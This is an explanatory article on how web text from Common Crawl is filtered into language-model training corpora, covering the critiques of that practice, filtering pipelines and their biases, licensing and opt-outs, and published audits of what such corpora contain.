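# Web-scale training data for language models: what it contains, what follows from it, and what developers assessed before release

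## How web text becomes a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on such models. Developers train them on a corpus, a collection of text that may run to trillions of words. Most of it comes from the public web, including news stories, forum threads, product pages, scientific abstracts, spam and abuse. Since at least 2021, critics have charged that developers gathered this text without knowing what was in it and released the models without assessing how they would affect people. To judge that criticism, readers need to know something about how text gets from a web page into a model.

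### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and quotes a few sentences from the web pages used. In one, a speaker who hates the word "perfume" adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'"

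Given the text up to the colon, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which had 50,257 entries for GPT-2. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make "parfum", the token that came next on the page, a little more likely in that position. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 4.6 if the model gave "parfum" a probability of 1%, and 0.7 if it gave 50%. The probability of a passage of n tokens is the product p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), in which each factor is the probability of one token given all those before it.

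A model that has learned some French will predict the end of the sentence about perfume better than one that has not. Training a model to predict text like this therefore also teaches it a little French, even though nobody labeled the sentence as a translation exercise.

This method needs a lot of text. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) point out in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that most sequences of even three or four words are rare. A small corpus therefore gives poor estimates of what follows them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), the OpenAI team behind GPT-3, found in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that loss fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing power for training. Their eight models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the curve does not isolate the effect of extra text. But a large model trained repeatedly on the same small corpus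 starts to memorize its passages instead of learning the patterns behind them. The web appealed to Brown and colleagues partly because it offered nearly a trillion words, enough to train their largest model without repeating any.

All this is pretraining, the first and largest stage. It produces a program that continues text. Given a question, such a program may add more questions, as many web pages do. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and shapes what it will and will not do. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a study for the Mozilla Foundation, describes how OpenAI made ChatGPT this way. Paid workers wrote model answers and ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the company then adjusted the model towards the replies they preferred. People can write and check this amount of data, but a pretraining corpus is too large for them to read. A chatbot's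 answers reflect both stages, so a polite answer does not show that the web text used in pretraining was harmless.

### Common Crawl

A web crawler is a program that fetches pages, stores copies and collects the links on them for later visits. Search companies run crawlers for their own use, while Common Crawl, a small American non-profit, runs one for public use. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, worried that the company's data could give it a monopoly on innovation. Common Crawl reports having about 18 staff and an archive of more than 10 petabytes, which goes back to 2008. Amazon hosts the files, and anyone can download them for free.

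Each crawl draws on a database of known addresses, which held about 25 billion in August 2023, according to staff Baack interviewed. The crawler cannot visit them all, so it ranks domains, such as wikipedia.org, by harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a domain from the rest of the web. In the standard formula, every other domain adds 1 divided by its distance in links, so a domain one link away adds 1 and a domain two links away adds a half. The score determines whether a domain enters the crawl and how many of its pages the crawler fetches. Pages the crawler has not fetched for a while get extra points.

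By Common Crawl's count, its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages and 371 tebibytes (about 408 terabytes) of uncompressed content. The October 2025 crawl held 2.61 billion pages, so the monthly crawls are not growing, and developers who want more text combine many of them. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts in two weeks. Of those addresses, 0.7 billion were new to the crawler and the rest were return visits. The plain text comes to under 6 tebibytes when compressed, compared with 85 for the raw captures, because much of the bulk is page code.

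Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that the archive covers a "very, very small" part of the web addresses that exist, and that it is "absolutely not true" that it contains the whole internet. It samples pages from each domain, so it doesn't have a complete copy even of Wikipedia. It obeys robots.txt, a file in which site owners list what crawlers should leave alone, and Facebook and *The New York Times* have used that file to block it from most or all of their pages. Its servers are in the United States, so sites with several language versions may send it the English one. In *Q2 2026 Update*, the executive director, Skrenta (2026), lists a dataset "representative of the open web" among the organisation's values and reports work on neglected languages. It is hard to say how representative the archive is, because nobody knows the size of the web it samples.

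Common Crawl also leaves its archive uncurated by design. Its staff fight spam, partly because networks of junk pages can trap the crawler, but they deliberately keep hate speech. According to Baack, the director's reason is that a researcher who wants to measure hate speech in some country needs to find it in the archive. Developers know the archive is uncurated and train on filtered versions of it.

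Common Crawl's openness has led to a dispute with publishers. In late 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that the archive had given AI companies a back door to paywalled news articles, and that the foundation appeared to be lying to publishers about it. Pixel Envy's *A Profile of Common Crawl* reprints the passage. Common Crawl called the allegation of lying "untrue", according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*.

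### From 40 gigabytes to 36 trillion tokens

GPT-2's developers rejected Common Crawl because too much of the text they saw in it was unintelligible. They wanted pages that people had found worth reading. As an easy way to approximate this, they collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's score for approval by other users. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly over 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes of text.

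GPT-3 needed far more text, so Brown and colleagues went back to Common Crawl. They filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 down to 570 gigabytes, added smaller collections and trained the model on 300 billion tokens. *The Pile* (2021), which presents an open corpus built by the research group EleutherAI, notes that the growing need for data had led developers of most large models to use Common Crawl for most or all of their text. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl.

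By 2025, the publicly documented models, including DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 and Qwen 3, had trained on 14 to 36 trillion tokens, according to *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). The upper figure is 120 times the number of tokens GPT-3 trained on. At three-quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 200,000 years to read 36 trillion tokens.

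### The charge

The best-known case against building models this way is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, 2021), written when the largest corpora were still under a terabyte. The title comes from the paper's description of a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, without reference to meaning. The paper also disputes the assumption that a corpus drawn from something as large as the web must represent everyone, an argument that does not depend on its description of language models.

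Bender and colleagues follow the text from its writers to the finished corpus and find that each step narrows the range of people represented. Internet users are younger than the world's population and more likely to live in rich countries. The sites that feed the corpora draw on an even narrower group. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up only 8.8–15% of Wikipedia's contributors in the surveys that Bender and colleagues cite. Harassment also pushes some people off the big platforms. Twitter has suspended the accounts of people who received death threats while leaving up the accounts that sent them. Those who move to quieter places, such as older people who blog about ageism, attract fewer links, and crawlers find pages through links. Common Crawl, for example, uses a link-based ranking called harmonic centrality.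 Filters then remove more text, and may remove the most from groups that were already poorly represented.

Bender and colleagues conclude from this that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up a larger share of English training data than of the general population. They infer this from who writes and what gets collected, without comparing a count of such views in a corpus with a survey of the public. The Reddit figures describe the site's users, who did not write most of the pages they linked to. The evidence that the range of voices narrows is much stronger than the evidence for exactly which views end up overrepresented. Bender and colleagues add that a corpus is a snapshot, so a model may keep using older language after a social movement has changed how people speak.

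They also criticize the lack of accountability. If a developer collects a dataset without documenting it, and it becomes too large to document afterwards, the developer has incurred what they call documentation debt. Nobody can then trace a fault in the model to its source, and the people it harms have no recourse. Their proposed remedy is to budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget covers. They also recommend holding pre-mortems, exercises in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. They advise doing this early, because researchers who have committed to an idea are less likely to change course.

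Bender and colleagues called the data "uncurated", but they knew that GPT-3's text had passed through a filter. Part of their objection was that nobody had measured what else the filter removed.

### The case for breadth

Developers had argued for broad training data before the critics wrote. Radford and colleagues considered the language systems of the time narrow experts. Each learned a single task from examples that people had labelled by hand, and could fail when the input changed slightly. The researchers thought it hopeless to repeat this for every task that someone might want, because the two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many tasks had covered 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective, and hundreds or thousands might be necessary. But the web already contained demonstrations of a great many tasks, such as the sentence about perfume. So Radford and colleagues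 wanted "as large and diverse a dataset as possible", and chose not to select pages to suit a particular test because they did not want to assume in advance what the model would be used for.

The results supported these expectations to a fair extent. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that the model outperformed systems trained specifically on Wikipedia, news or books when tested on those domains. It remained far behind specialised systems at translation and summarising. It could still translate a little between French and English, although its developers had filtered the training data for English and left only about 10 megabytes of French.

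Brown and colleagues also argued that the more powerful a model is and the narrower its training data, the more easily it learns accidental patterns that fail elsewhere. A broad corpus makes those patterns less useful during training. Broad data also seemed to give models more knowledge. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% without being shown examples or looking anything up, while T5-11B, a smaller Google model with extra training on question answering, scored 50.1%. GPT-3 was about sixteen times larger, so the breadth of its data cannot explain the whole difference.

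Some of the reliance on Common Crawl had a weaker justification, which was to follow what others had done, whatever the merits of that practice. BigScience, an international project that built an open model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version partly because leaving it out would have undermined comparisons with earlier models.

The developers, Radford and colleagues, used "diversity" to mean a range of tasks and subjects, while critics such as Bender and colleagues used it to mean a range of people whose views the text reflects. WebText, which Reddit users in effect selected, probably had plenty of the first kind and little of the second. High scores on quizzes and reading tests support the developers' claim but neither support nor weaken the critics' claim.

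Later work has shown that a corpus's size is less of an obstacle to documenting it than it looked in 2021. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) explains why EleutherAI included each source in its corpus. Langlais and colleagues assembled about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed or out-of-copyright text, nearly seven times what GPT-3 trained on, and recorded the source address and licence for the vast majority of it. They did this largely by choosing text that comes with records, from governments, libraries and scientific publishers. Most web pages have no such records, and a licence does not indicate whose views a page expresses. The two models Langlais and colleagues trained on their corpus performed about as well as others of their size, but both were small, so it is still unclear whether a frontier developer could work under the same licensing rule.

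The blunter, popular version of the criticism is that developers trained models on "unfiltered" web text and that nobody analysed the impact. How much of this is true depends on what developers removed from the text, how the text they kept affects models and the world, and whether developers studied those effects before release or could have done so.

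## What filtering removes and what it leaves

Models trained on raw web text perform poorly, so developers first run Common Crawl's archive through a pipeline, a series of programs that each remove some pages or parts of pages. Quality filters remove text that developers judge useless for training, such as spam and broken pages. Harm filters remove text because of what a model might learn from it, such as abuse or weapons knowledge. Rights filters remove text because of its licence, its owner's opt-out or the personal data in it. The word "unfiltered" is therefore ambiguous, because developers can filter a corpus heavily for quality and hardly at all for harm or rights.

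Most of the evidence comes from open corpora, whose builders publish their methods. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) observe in *The FineWeb Datasets* that companies often treat their own methods as trade secrets. Even Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download, was released without its training data. Leading companies' pipelines may therefore differ from the published ones.

### A thousand pages

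*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that discards about 88% of the pages from Common Crawl. The pipeline produced RefinedWeb, an English corpus of five trillion tokens drawn entirely from the web, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used for its Falcon models.

The pipeline checks each page's address first because doing so takes almost no computation. It drops pages from a list of 4.6 million domains, mostly pornographic, violent, gambling or fraudulent sites, and scores other addresses for words that suggest similar content. The team wrote its own detailed rules after finding that commonly used blocklists also covered popular blogging platforms and pop-culture sites.

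Next, a program extracts the main text from the page code, leaving out menus, advertisements and footers. Common Crawl supplies plain-text versions of its pages, but these still contain much of that clutter. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of cleaner extraction in *DataComp-LM*, a public test bed in which researchers train identical models on differently prepared data. On their main score, where 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect answers, a model trained on Common Crawl's plain text reached 20.7. Models trained on more carefully extracted text reached 24.1 and 24.5.

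A small classifier then predicts each page's language from sequences of characters, and the pipeline drops pages that are not in English or that contain no natural text. This leaves 480 of the 1,000 pages. Most of the 520 removed pages were in other languages, so the decision to build an English corpus accounts for a good part of the overall removal rate.

The next rules target machine-made junk. They drop pages that repeat themselves, run to an unusual length or contain too many symbols, and they delete stray lines such as navigation buttons and counts of likes. If this tidying would delete more than 5% of a page, the whole page goes. About 230 pages remain. (The RefinedWeb team measured its later stages partly in tokens, so these page counts are approximate.)

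Rules like these are crude, and small changes to them matter. C4, a corpus that Google researchers built from a single crawl of April 2019, keeps only lines that end in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tried that rule while building FineWeb, it produced the largest gain of any single C4 rule on a test of sentence completion, but it deleted about 30% of all tokens. To find rules that deleted less, they compared a better and a worse version of the same crawl on more than 50 statistics, such as average line length. This yielded 16 candidate rules, and they kept the three that most improved the models they trained. One of the three drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, which removes about 10% of tokens.

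### Removing duplicates

Web data contains many duplicates, including reposted articles, standard licences and pages captured in several crawls. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, so developers try to keep only one copy of each. Comparing every page with every other would take too long, so most pipelines use a shortcut called MinHash.

FineWeb's deduplication program cuts each document into overlapping sequences of five words, uses a hash function to turn every sequence into a number, and keeps only the smallest number. Two documents get the same smallest number with probability s, where s is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. The program does this with 112 hash functions, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one group. The probability of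 that is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is about 5% when s is 0.5, 77% when s is 0.75, and above 99.9% when s is 0.9.

RefinedWeb combines a stricter version of MinHash with a search for exact repeats longer than 50 tokens. About 120 of the original 1,000 pages remain.

Removing more duplicates does not always improve a corpus. The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, working back from the newest, and deleted as much as 90% of the oldest crawls. This hardly improved their models. They then trained one model on the text that was kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the text that was removed from it. The removed text produced the better model, and the text that was kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and turn up in later crawls, so their older copies are deleted as duplicates, whereas a junk page may appear only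 once and be kept. The team instead removed duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion of the 36 trillion tokens that had passed the basic filters. Further rules reduced FineWeb to 15 trillion.

### Classifiers that grade pages

The RefinedWeb pipeline ends there. The RefinedWeb team avoided machine-learned filters, except for identifying language, because they feared introducing further biases. Li and colleagues did filter for quality with a machine-learned model, and found this key to a good corpus. They trained a simple classifier on about 200,000 examples of text they wanted and the same number of random web documents. They then scored every remaining page by its resemblance to the wanted examples and kept the top 10%. This would leave 12 of the 1,000 pages in the imaginary batch. The share they actually kept was close to that, at 3.8 trillion of the original 240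 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, or 1.6%.

What the filter keeps depends on the choice of wanted examples. For GPT-3, OpenAI had used Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit. Li and colleagues got better results by combining OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, with highly rated posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. Their models scored 41.0 with this mixture and 37.5 with an approximation of GPT-3's. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the wanted examples as mostly instructions, questions and answers on a broad range of topics, with little encyclopaedic or bookish prose. The 12 surviving pages are therefore the ones that most resemble a helpful answer to somebody's question.

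The FineWeb team made a similar classifier for educational value. They had Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model to imitate the grades, and kept pages that scored 3 or higher. The resulting subset, FineWeb-Edu, contains 1.3 trillion of the original 15 trillion tokens. A model trained on it scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 46% for a model trained on the same number of tokens from FineWeb.

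In this work, "quality" has come to mean whatever raises test scores. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of a page's quality were of limited use in choosing training text.

### Heavy filtering for quality, light filtering for harm and rights

The RefinedWeb team discarded nearly nine-tenths of Common Crawl, then automatically scored the rest for rude or disrespectful language. It scored about as toxic as EleutherAI's corpus, The Pile, which is also filtered, so the comparison does not show how much abuse the pipeline removed. The only step aimed at harmful content was a check of web addresses, which cannot catch a vicious comment on a respectable site. No step removes personal data or checks licences.

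FineWeb's builders used a blocklist of adult sites and replaced email and IP addresses in the published version, which is a limited rights filter. They released the collection under an open licence, but Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that such a licence covers only the collection, and the copyright in each page stays with its author. Li and colleagues would like others to extend their test bed to fairness and safety, among other areas.

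Some developers have filtered more heavily. The Allen Institute for AI used classifiers to remove toxic text from Dolma, its open corpus, and Google DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch system to keep explicit pages out of the data for its Gopher model. The popular charge is therefore wrong about quality filters, which nearly all developers use, and partly right about harm filters, which range from a list of addresses to trained classifiers.

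How researchers choose filters helps explain the imbalance. FineWeb and DataComp-LM trained a model on each version of their data and kept the version that scored best on tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. A filter that removed a lot of abuse but left those scores unchanged would show no benefit, so developers have to decide separately to remove harmful content.

A quality filter can still remove harmful text by accident. The FineWeb team tested how well their models predicted text from various sources. The model trained on all of FineWeb generally did better than the FineWeb-Edu model on 4chan, Gab and the misogynist forums of the "manosphere", which suggests that the educational filter had removed much of that kind of writing. The full-FineWeb model also did better on tweets in African American English. A filter that keeps whatever resembles a school lesson can remove ordinary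 conversation in dialect along with slur-filled forums. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an audit of African American Language in 12 corpora, uses FineWeb-Edu only as a baseline, because that dataset favours educational content over diverse everyday language.

### The word list that emptied too much

C4's main harm filter removed any page containing a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was first used to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the list to find out what it had removed.

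The English text started at 1.4 trillion tokens. Rule-based cleaning cut this to 198 billion, and the word list cut it again to 156 billion. The list removed about 8% of the remaining pages but 21% of the tokens, so a removed page was on average about three times as long as one that stayed. A long document has more chances to contain a listed word, even one used innocently.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law and politics. Pages that mentioned sexual orientations were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". Most were the kind of text the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive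 nor sexual. The list can also miss abuse that contains none of its words.

In the most cited result, Dodge and colleagues identified dialects with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and census data. They found that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. After filtering, African American English made up 0.07% of C4.

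Calculating back from those rates puts its share at only about 0.11% before the word list was applied. The list made the shortage considerably worse, but most of it was already there. That earlier shortage could have come from who publishes on the web, what the crawler collects, or C4's requirement that a language detector give a page at least a 99% probability of being English. Some of it may be measurement error, because a model built from tweets may fail to recognise a dialect in longer writing.

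Dodge and colleagues recommended against word lists altogether. The RefinedWeb team also objected that such lists easily block medical and legal pages, and filtered pages by address instead. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) has since made such choices easier to check. It provides counts of web domains in 96 crawls before filtering, and the page addresses in C4, RefinedWeb and another filtered corpus, CulturaX.

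### Whose writing counts as high quality

Classifiers are less crude than word lists, but they learn from examples that someone has to choose. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) used the published description of the GPT-3 quality filter to rebuild it, training a classifier to separate Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They tested it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, writing that varies by place and wealth but stays within one genre.

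Articles from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by about one percentage point, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with degrees. The effects add up when a rich suburb is compared with a poor rural county, but all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points.

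The filter's scores were no better a guide to other kinds of merit. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores. Among books that had won Pulitzer Prizes, non-fiction scored high while poetry and plays scored low. For essays from an English exam, the question the candidate had answered predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

These results are scores that a replica of GPT-3's filter gave to student journalism, so they do not show how many pages of each kind GPT-3's developers actually lost. They do support Bender and colleagues' suspicion that filters further narrow the range of voices, in this case by class and geography. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite the work as evidence that developers' values enter a model through its quality filter.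 Newer classifiers use different examples, so they may well favour different people. A classifier that selects friendly explanations might score informal writing higher than GPT-3's did, or it might be just as narrow in a different way.

### Starting from permission

All these pipelines collect whatever the crawler can reach and then discard most of it. Developers could instead start with text whose owners have agreed to its reuse. Kandpal and colleagues tried this with the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, old books, open-source code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Every source had to be in the public domain or carry a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the work for any purpose, which rules out the common "non-commercial" licences.

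Those licences were difficult to check because people repost copyrighted work under licences they have no right to grant, a practice known as licence laundering. For web pages, the team searched 52 crawls for Creative Commons notices and then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand, because a notice may apply only to a photograph on the page. They rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because its licence information was unreliable, but Langlais and colleagues used it for the scientific part of Common Corpus. These teams built the two largest collections of "open" text, and they disagreed about what was safe to include.

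Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a filtered version of their collection, the Common Pile. The one trained on 1 trillion tokens beat models of the same size trained with the same amount of computation, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and programming but weaker on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The researchers suggest that it was weaker on HellaSwag because the Common Pile contains little text from personal blogs and tutorials or about hobbies and sport, which helps most on that test. Such text is scarce in the collection because people who write about their hobbies seldom attach a licence.

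The second model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and performed about as well as Llama 2. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach that total. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat it on most tests, but it probably would have done so however the training text was licensed, because it had 18 times as much of it.

In a more controlled comparison, the team trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. FineWeb gave the best results on most tests, but the Common Pile mixture did best on academic knowledge. It also beat Common Corpus on every test, though the tests were in English and Common Corpus has much less English text. But Common Corpus holds at least 10 billion tokens in each of nine languages. Langlais and colleagues compared it with the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found that less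 than 2% of pages overlapped. Much openly licensed text sits in PDF files and library archives that ordinary web pipelines miss, so collecting it would help even a developer who intends to use the whole web.

### What it costs to respect an opt-out

A less demanding rule is to use the web but leave out sites whose owners object. Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt file only at the time of each visit, so if a newspaper began blocking crawlers in 2023, its pages from 2015 are still in the archive and in corpora made from it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the objections retroactively. They removed from FineWeb-Edu every page from any site that was blocking at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which reduced the number of tokens by 8%.

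They then trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the one that respected the opt-outs averaged 42.8%, a difference too small to be meaningful. When the team removed another 1,158 news publishers, as if the whole industry had opted out, the average was 42.6%. However, the model that respected opt-outs did worse on facts usually found in tables and on statements written to mislead it.

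One reason that removing the sites that opted out reduced performance so little is that much of their text remained in the corpus. Fan and colleagues found runs of 50 tokens that matched *New York Times* pages in 0.354% of documents in the full corpus, and in 0.267% after removing those sites. About three-quarters of the overlap remained, much of it in articles republished elsewhere. An opt-out applies to a web address, so it does not cover copies of the text at other addresses. The experiment therefore shows that obeying robots.txt has little effect on performance, but it did not test the effect of removing the objecting publishers' work entirely.

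Medicine was the exception. The team took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, none from sites that had opted out, and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without pages from medical sites that had opted out. With those pages, the model scored 63.0% rather than 61.4% on questions from biomedical research, and 46.9% rather than 44.5% on a set of health and science claims. In a shorter experiment, with 100 billion tokens in all, the medical pages made no consistent difference.

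A frontier developer using only openly licensed text would face a shortage. Training on 36 trillion tokens would take 18 passes through Common Corpus, and repeated text becomes less useful with each pass. Nobody has shown that a large model can learn enough that way, although the results at 7 billion parameters are better than many developers would have predicted in 2020. Respecting opt-outs removed so little text that supply was hardly a problem as of January 2025, though more sites have been opting out. It may still weaken specialist knowledge in frontier models. A gap in medicine appeared only after longer training, so it could grow in a model trained for longer still, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models tested are too small to rule that out.

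## What is known about the contents of training corpora

Finding out what remains in a corpus after filtering requires counting its contents, because a list of filters shows only what the developer tried to remove. Outside researchers have done this for about 20 corpora that anyone can download. Nobody has published a comparable count for the training data of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

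### Where C4's text comes from

C4, which comes from a single 2019 crawl, holds about 365 million documents. Dodge and colleagues traced their sources and found that patents.google.com supplied the most tokens of any website. A second patent site was in the top ten. Wikipedia, large newspapers, open-access science publishers and a site that gives stock tips also ranked high. The 25 largest sources had little overlap with the 25 most visited websites. American military sites supplied 34 million tokens, about 0.02% of the corpus.

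The ranking of sites depends on whether it counts tokens or pages. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, counted pages and found *The New York Times* in first place, presumably because a patent is much longer than a news story. The newspaper still contributed less than 0.05% of the pages, so a list of the biggest sites describes very little of the corpus.

The patents also show that training corpora contained machine-written text before chatbots existed. Google machine-translates foreign patents into English, and more than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filing in another language. This share is an upper limit for machine-translated patents, since some of these offices also accept an English version from the applicant. For some older patents, software first converted scans to text, with the usual misspellings and missing words, and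 another program then translated the result.

Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's text by looking up when the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages, first recorded each of a million page addresses. About 92% of the dates fell between 2011 and 2019. The estimate is rough because the Archive sometimes saves a page months after it appears, and it had records for only about 65% of C4's addresses.

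*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) estimated where C4's pages came from using server locations. Of 175,000 sampled pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 100 of those pages, India hosted 3.4, and Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines together hosted about 0.2, although these four countries have the largest English-speaking populations after the United States. The figures probably overstate the American share of the writers, since an Indian newspaper may rent a server in Virginia, but the error would have to be very large for C4 to reflect where English speakers live.

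### Duplicates, contact details and abuse

Elazar and colleagues built a search index and a counting program to analyze ten English-language corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama). One of the ten contains mainly image captions, and another mainly computer code. The study was one of the first to measure several large corpora in the same way.

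Two documents are exact duplicates if their text is identical. About half of RedPajama's documents had at least one exact duplicate elsewhere in the corpus. In a version of OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times. C4 had no exact duplicates because its builders had removed them, but it still contained groups of pages made from one template, such as a reverse phone directory with a separate page for each number. Removing exact duplicates leaves such pages in the corpus, although a model learns almost nothing new from them.

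To look for personal data, the team searched for patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. They estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers, or about one phone number for every 19 documents. More than 90% of the checked matches were genuine. For the English part of mC4, a much larger relative of C4, they estimated 4 billion phone numbers, but only 66% of the checked matches were genuine. Many of the genuine numbers must belong to businesses, and pattern matching can't separate those from private ones. It also misses names, home addresses and medical details, which have no fixed format. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much private information a corpus holds, but they do show that ordinary cleaning doesn't remove all of it.

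Estimates of abusive text are even less certain. Elazar and colleagues found toxic language in between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, when they used an automatic classifier, and in 0.01% to 16.6% when they used a list of toxic terms. The low ends of these ranges differ by a factor of 100, so a figure for how much of a corpus is toxic means little without the method used to produce it.

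Corpora also contain the tests that developers use to measure their models. A test's creators may have built it from web text, or somebody may have uploaded it later. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact matches to test data. For QNLI, which asks whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question, they found 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. A model gains little from having seen only the sentence. The problem is worse when the corpus contains the answer. For five tests of summarising and similar tasks, C4 contained between 2% and 25% of the reference answers, depending on the test.

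Elazar and colleagues checked 82 tests against four corpora and found no substantial overlap for 67 of them. But one of the corpora, RedPajama, contained the full input of every example in COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. They counted an example if all parts of its input appeared somewhere in one document. This method gives an upper limit on the number of exact copies, but it would miss paraphrased test questions.

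### Languages other than English

Developers who build corpora in a hundred languages can't skim most of them for junk, as an English speaker can with C4, and they have often released the corpora without anyone having looked at the text. For *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) recruited 51 volunteers who together knew about 70 languages. For each language in a corpus, a volunteer took up to 100 random lines and marked each as correct, in the wrong language, or not language at all.

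"Quality at a Glance" examined samples from 205 language collections in five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples did not contain a single correct line. Three of the datasets consist of sentence pairs for training translation systems, and in two of those, fewer than 30% of pairs were correct on average. The other two datasets, OSCAR and mC4, contain the kind of text that developers use to train language models. In mC4, 72% of lines were correct when every language counted equally, and 93% when languages were weighted by their amount of text. For OSCAR, the figures were 87% and 99%.

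The higher figures describe the corpus as a whole, and the lower ones are closer to what a speaker of a small language would find. In nine of the 48 mC4 languages examined, less than half the sample was usable. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest languages, and only one person rated each line, so these are rough estimates and not averages for all the languages in the datasets. A basic check is also quick, since a volunteer could mark 100 lines of pure junk in under two minutes, often without speaking the language.

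Chinese corpora have problems that scarcity can't explain, because Chinese text is plentiful. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for spam using byte-pair encoding (BPE), a technique developers use to build a model's vocabulary. It starts with small units of text and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. If thousands of pages repeat the same casino slogan, the slogan becomes a single token. The team ran BPE on a small sample of each corpus, collected web search results for each token, and had a language model sort the tokens into normal content and five kinds of "pollution": pornography, gambling, gaming, online video, and meaningless fragments. The model's labels matched expert labels 97% of the time.

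In the Chinese part of OSCAR, 83% of the counted tokens were polluted, mostly by pornography. In mC4, 25% were polluted, mostly by gambling content. Pollution was below 1% in each of five corpora whose builders had specifically collected Chinese text, often from trusted sources or with quality filters.

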